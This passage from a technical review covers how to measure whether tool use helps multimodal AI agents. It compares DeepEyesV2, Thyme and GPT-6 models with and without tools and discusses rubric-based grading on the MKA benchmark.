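Guo and colleagues trained the text reasoner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from DeepEyesV2's training pool. They had a larger model rewrite the worked solutions without tool calls. This setting estimates what a model can learn from similar questions without being taught to use tools.

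Turning the tools off did little harm overall. DeepEyesV2 scored higher without them on nine of the 15 benchmarks. Thyme scored higher with them on nine, usually by less than a point. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools on, 93.2% were also solved by DeepEyesV2 with tools off, by the text reasoner or by both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These two percentages may understate how useful the tools were, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two different models gets it right. Based on the published counts, DeepEyesV2 with tools off solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with tools on, and Thyme solved about 91%.

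Thyme's 96.0% overlap is also weak evidence about its tool calls. "With tools" here means tools were available, whether or not the agent called one. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on 28,144 questions, nearly all of them, but Thyme called one on only 804. Most of Thyme's overlap therefore comes from questions on which it made no call in either setting.

A second analysis avoids this problem by counting only questions on which the agent called a tool. The table gives the percentage of these questions with each of four outcomes, compared first with the same agent with tools off and then with the text reasoner.

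| Outcome | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2: tools off | DeepEyesV2: text reasoner | Thyme: tools off | Thyme: text reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success kept | Right | Right | 52.3 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Failure unrepaired | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| Error corrected | Wrong | Right | 9.3 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Error introduced | Right | Wrong | 9.4 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

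Tool use corrected about as many errors as it introduced in every comparison except the one on TreeBench, a test of fine visual detail. On visual mathematics, where a calculator should help, DeepEyesV2 corrected 11.4% and introduced 11.6%, while another 37.1% stayed wrong. On TreeBench, it corrected 19.3% and introduced 10.9% compared with its performance without tools.

Guo and colleagues also had an LLM judge look for calls that returned new, correct information which the agent then used properly. On the questions with such calls, DeepEyesV2 still answered 59.7% correctly with tools off, and Thyme answered 79.4% correctly.

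The last two settings keep only the tool calls or only their results, to test which part matters. On the chart benchmark ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% with only its calls and 80.2% with only the results. On the mathematics benchmark MathVerse, it scored 52.2%, 48.0% and 40.2%. Thyme's scores changed little in either setting, as expected, since it seldom calls a tool.

Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2 depends more on the format of the call than on the result. But the retained call also contains the agent's code. If that code is "(18.50 + 21.50) * 0.15", the agent has already read the prices and chosen the formula, and only the arithmetic remains. Writing out the calculation may have helped DeepEyesV2, whatever the format.

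Overall, these agents appear to have learned how to make calls more reliably than they learned when a call would change the answer. DeepEyesV2's results support this, and *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open multimodal agents overuse tools when direct reasoning would be enough. Thyme's results are weaker evidence because it made so few calls, and two small agents can't represent the field.

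The prompt that turned the tools off was also unlike anything in the agents' training, which by itself could lower their scores. Thyme's score on MathVerse fell from 47.3% to 41.6% with tools off, although it had called a tool on only 48 of the 3,940 questions. Losing those calls could have lowered its score by at most 1.2 points, so the prompt probably caused most of the drop.

### Stronger models with and without tools

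Models of all sizes gained much more from tools in OpenVLHarness. Zhou and colleagues ran each model on the same 22 benchmarks with and without their system. The next table shows average scores. The last two columns give errors corrected and introduced as a share of all questions compared, calculated from the published counts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Corrected | Introduced |
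|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 45.4 | 19.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 44.4 | 55.7 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.8 | 56.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.7 | 64.3 | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.4 | 66.1 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | 70.2 | 9.9 | 3.0 |

GPT-6 Astra corrected errors at about the same rate as DeepEyesV2 but introduced a third as many. It improved on all 22 benchmarks, by an average of 15.0 points on web search benchmarks and 5.2 points on spatial reasoning.

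The kind of tool probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. DeepEyesV2 and Thyme mostly wrote code that processed an image they had already been given. OpenVLHarness supplies things the model lacks, such as web pages and a detector that can outline dozens of objects. Both papers used V*, a benchmark of small details in images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.2% on it with and without tools, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 93.7% to 97.4% with tools, a gain of seven questions.

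Zhou and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gains. One was that the longer prompt describing the tools helped by itself, but on questions where the models made no call, scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.8 points. The other was that extra computation helped, but GPT-6 Luna averaged 48.0% with no tools and maximum reasoning effort, compared with 56.5% with tools and medium effort. The run without tools cost more than three times as much in model usage, though this comparison leaves out the cost of running the tools.

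The results don't show that tools help regardless of the software a model runs in. When GPT-6 Luna worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it averaged 43.8%, two points below its score with no tools. Results on other benchmarks are also mixed. Gemini 3 Pro gained about nine points from tools on AgentVista, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without them on VisualToolBench.

In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) removed a single tool instead of all of them. Their benchmark, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) from Google DeepMind, gives the agent file names, and the agent needs an image-viewing tool to see any pictures in the files. Without that tool, Gemini 4 Carbon's overall score fell by 4.6 points. On GDPval, an earlier benchmark of office work, the model scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it, because it could get what it needed from spreadsheets and machine-readable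 text.

Gemini's loss of 4.6 points seems small for an agent that can no longer see, but it still had a code tool. It used the tool to convert pictures into text characters and measure shapes in drawings, taking 28% more turns and writing 40% more output. These workarounds recovered part of the score on clean drawings, but in case studies with photographs and medical images, scores on the harder criteria fell by 34–72 points. The effect of removing a tool therefore depends on what the agent can use instead.

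### Testing whether tools made the difference

To find out whether tools help a model with a particular question, an evaluator can run the same model on that question several times with tools on and several times with tools off. The effect is the difference between the two success rates:

effect of tools = success rate with tools − success rate without tools

Comparing single runs can be misleading. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without tools. With one run in each setting, there is a 25% chance that the tools will appear to correct an error and a 25% chance that they will appear to introduce one. DeepEyesV2's nearly equal rates of 9.3% and 9.4% could partly reflect this noise, or they could be real gains and losses that cancel out.

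Thyme's results suggest how large the noise can be. The model called a tool on only 16 of about 7,500 chart questions, yet its answers changed between right and wrong on about 4% of all the questions in the call-only and result-only settings. The missing calls or results can't account for that many changes.

With ten runs in each setting, four versions of the restaurant bill might give these results:

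| Photograph | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 10 | Tools aren't needed |
| Very small print | 1 | 9 | Tools make the difference |
| Partly smudged | 5 | 5 | Tools have no clear effect |
| Unusual typeface that ReadText misreads | 8 | 3 | Tools do harm |

Ten runs can reveal only large effects on a single question. If the true success rate is 50% in both settings, a difference of two or three correct answers would often occur by chance. Averaging over many questions gives a much more precise result.

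Evaluators should compare success rates with and without tools instead of asking whether the model ever succeeded without them. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts. Allowing more attempts without tools therefore makes more problems seem not to need them.

A third set of runs, in which the agent makes its call but gets a blank result, would show whether the returned information mattered. The prompts should also be as similar as possible, and the model should have the same budget in each setting. Zhou and colleagues used the same questions in both settings and averaged three runs for the Qwen3-VL models, but ran the GPT-6 models only once. GPT-6 Astra improved on every benchmark, so its average gain is probably not due to chance, but its published figures are much less reliable for individual questions.

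### Grading the finished work

MKA grades what the agent produces, not the calls it makes. Its 200 tasks come from 83 occupations and include an average of seven files each, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and medical scans. In one published example, the agent has to identify a city from an unlabeled map, combine it with data on buildings and sunlight, and write a report that ranks the best council roofs for solar panels.

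Experts wrote a rubric for each task, a list of about 71 things that the finished work should contain. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and the score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A judge based on GPT-6 Luna opens the finished files and checks the pages and details such as spreadsheet formulas. In a study of 50 tasks, it agreed with human experts 96.2% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had marked as failed. The study covered only criteria with weights of 3 or more, so agreement on minor formatting may differ.

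The headline score leaves out the roughly 45% of criteria that four earlier models could all meet consistently, because leading models pass more than 95% of them. On the rest, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 53.0% and GPT-6 Astra 50.2%. The differences among the top three are within the margin of error.

Rubrics avoid the main weakness of reference trajectories, since any route to the right result gets full credit. They also give partial credit, so an agent that misses one detail doesn't fail the whole task.

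A rubric can distinguish some mistakes that get the same parameter score. Suppose the user wants a short report on the restaurant bill. One agent misreads the price of the second dish as 27.50, and another reads the prices correctly but includes the drink.

| Criterion | Weight | Price misread | Drink included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the second dish at 21.50 | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Gives the food total as 40.00 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
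| Gives the tip as 6.00 | 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Shows amounts to two decimal places | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| **Score** | | **17%** | **33%** |

Both agents sent Calculator a wrong expression, so they would get the same strict parameter score. Because the report has to list the prices, the rubric shows that only the first agent got the price wrong. If the report had to give only the tip, the rubric could not distinguish the two mistakes.

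The example also shows how one error can make an agent fail several criteria. In MKA, 29.5% of the criteria are marked as dependent on others, but the score counts every failure regardless of these links. Singh and colleagues keep the links in the data so that evaluators can use them to diagnose failures. In the example, an evaluator can trace the wrong tip back through the food total to the misread price, which is the error to fix.

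The rubric can't show where the 27.50 came from. ReadText may have returned it, the agent may itself have misread the photograph, or the agent may have read the price correctly and copied it wrongly into the report. The evaluator can tell these apart only from the record of calls.

The score also doesn't measure how much work the agent did or whether any of it was redundant. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 129 turns per task and Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 47, for nearly the same result. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) puts their costs at $31.97 and $6.29 per task.
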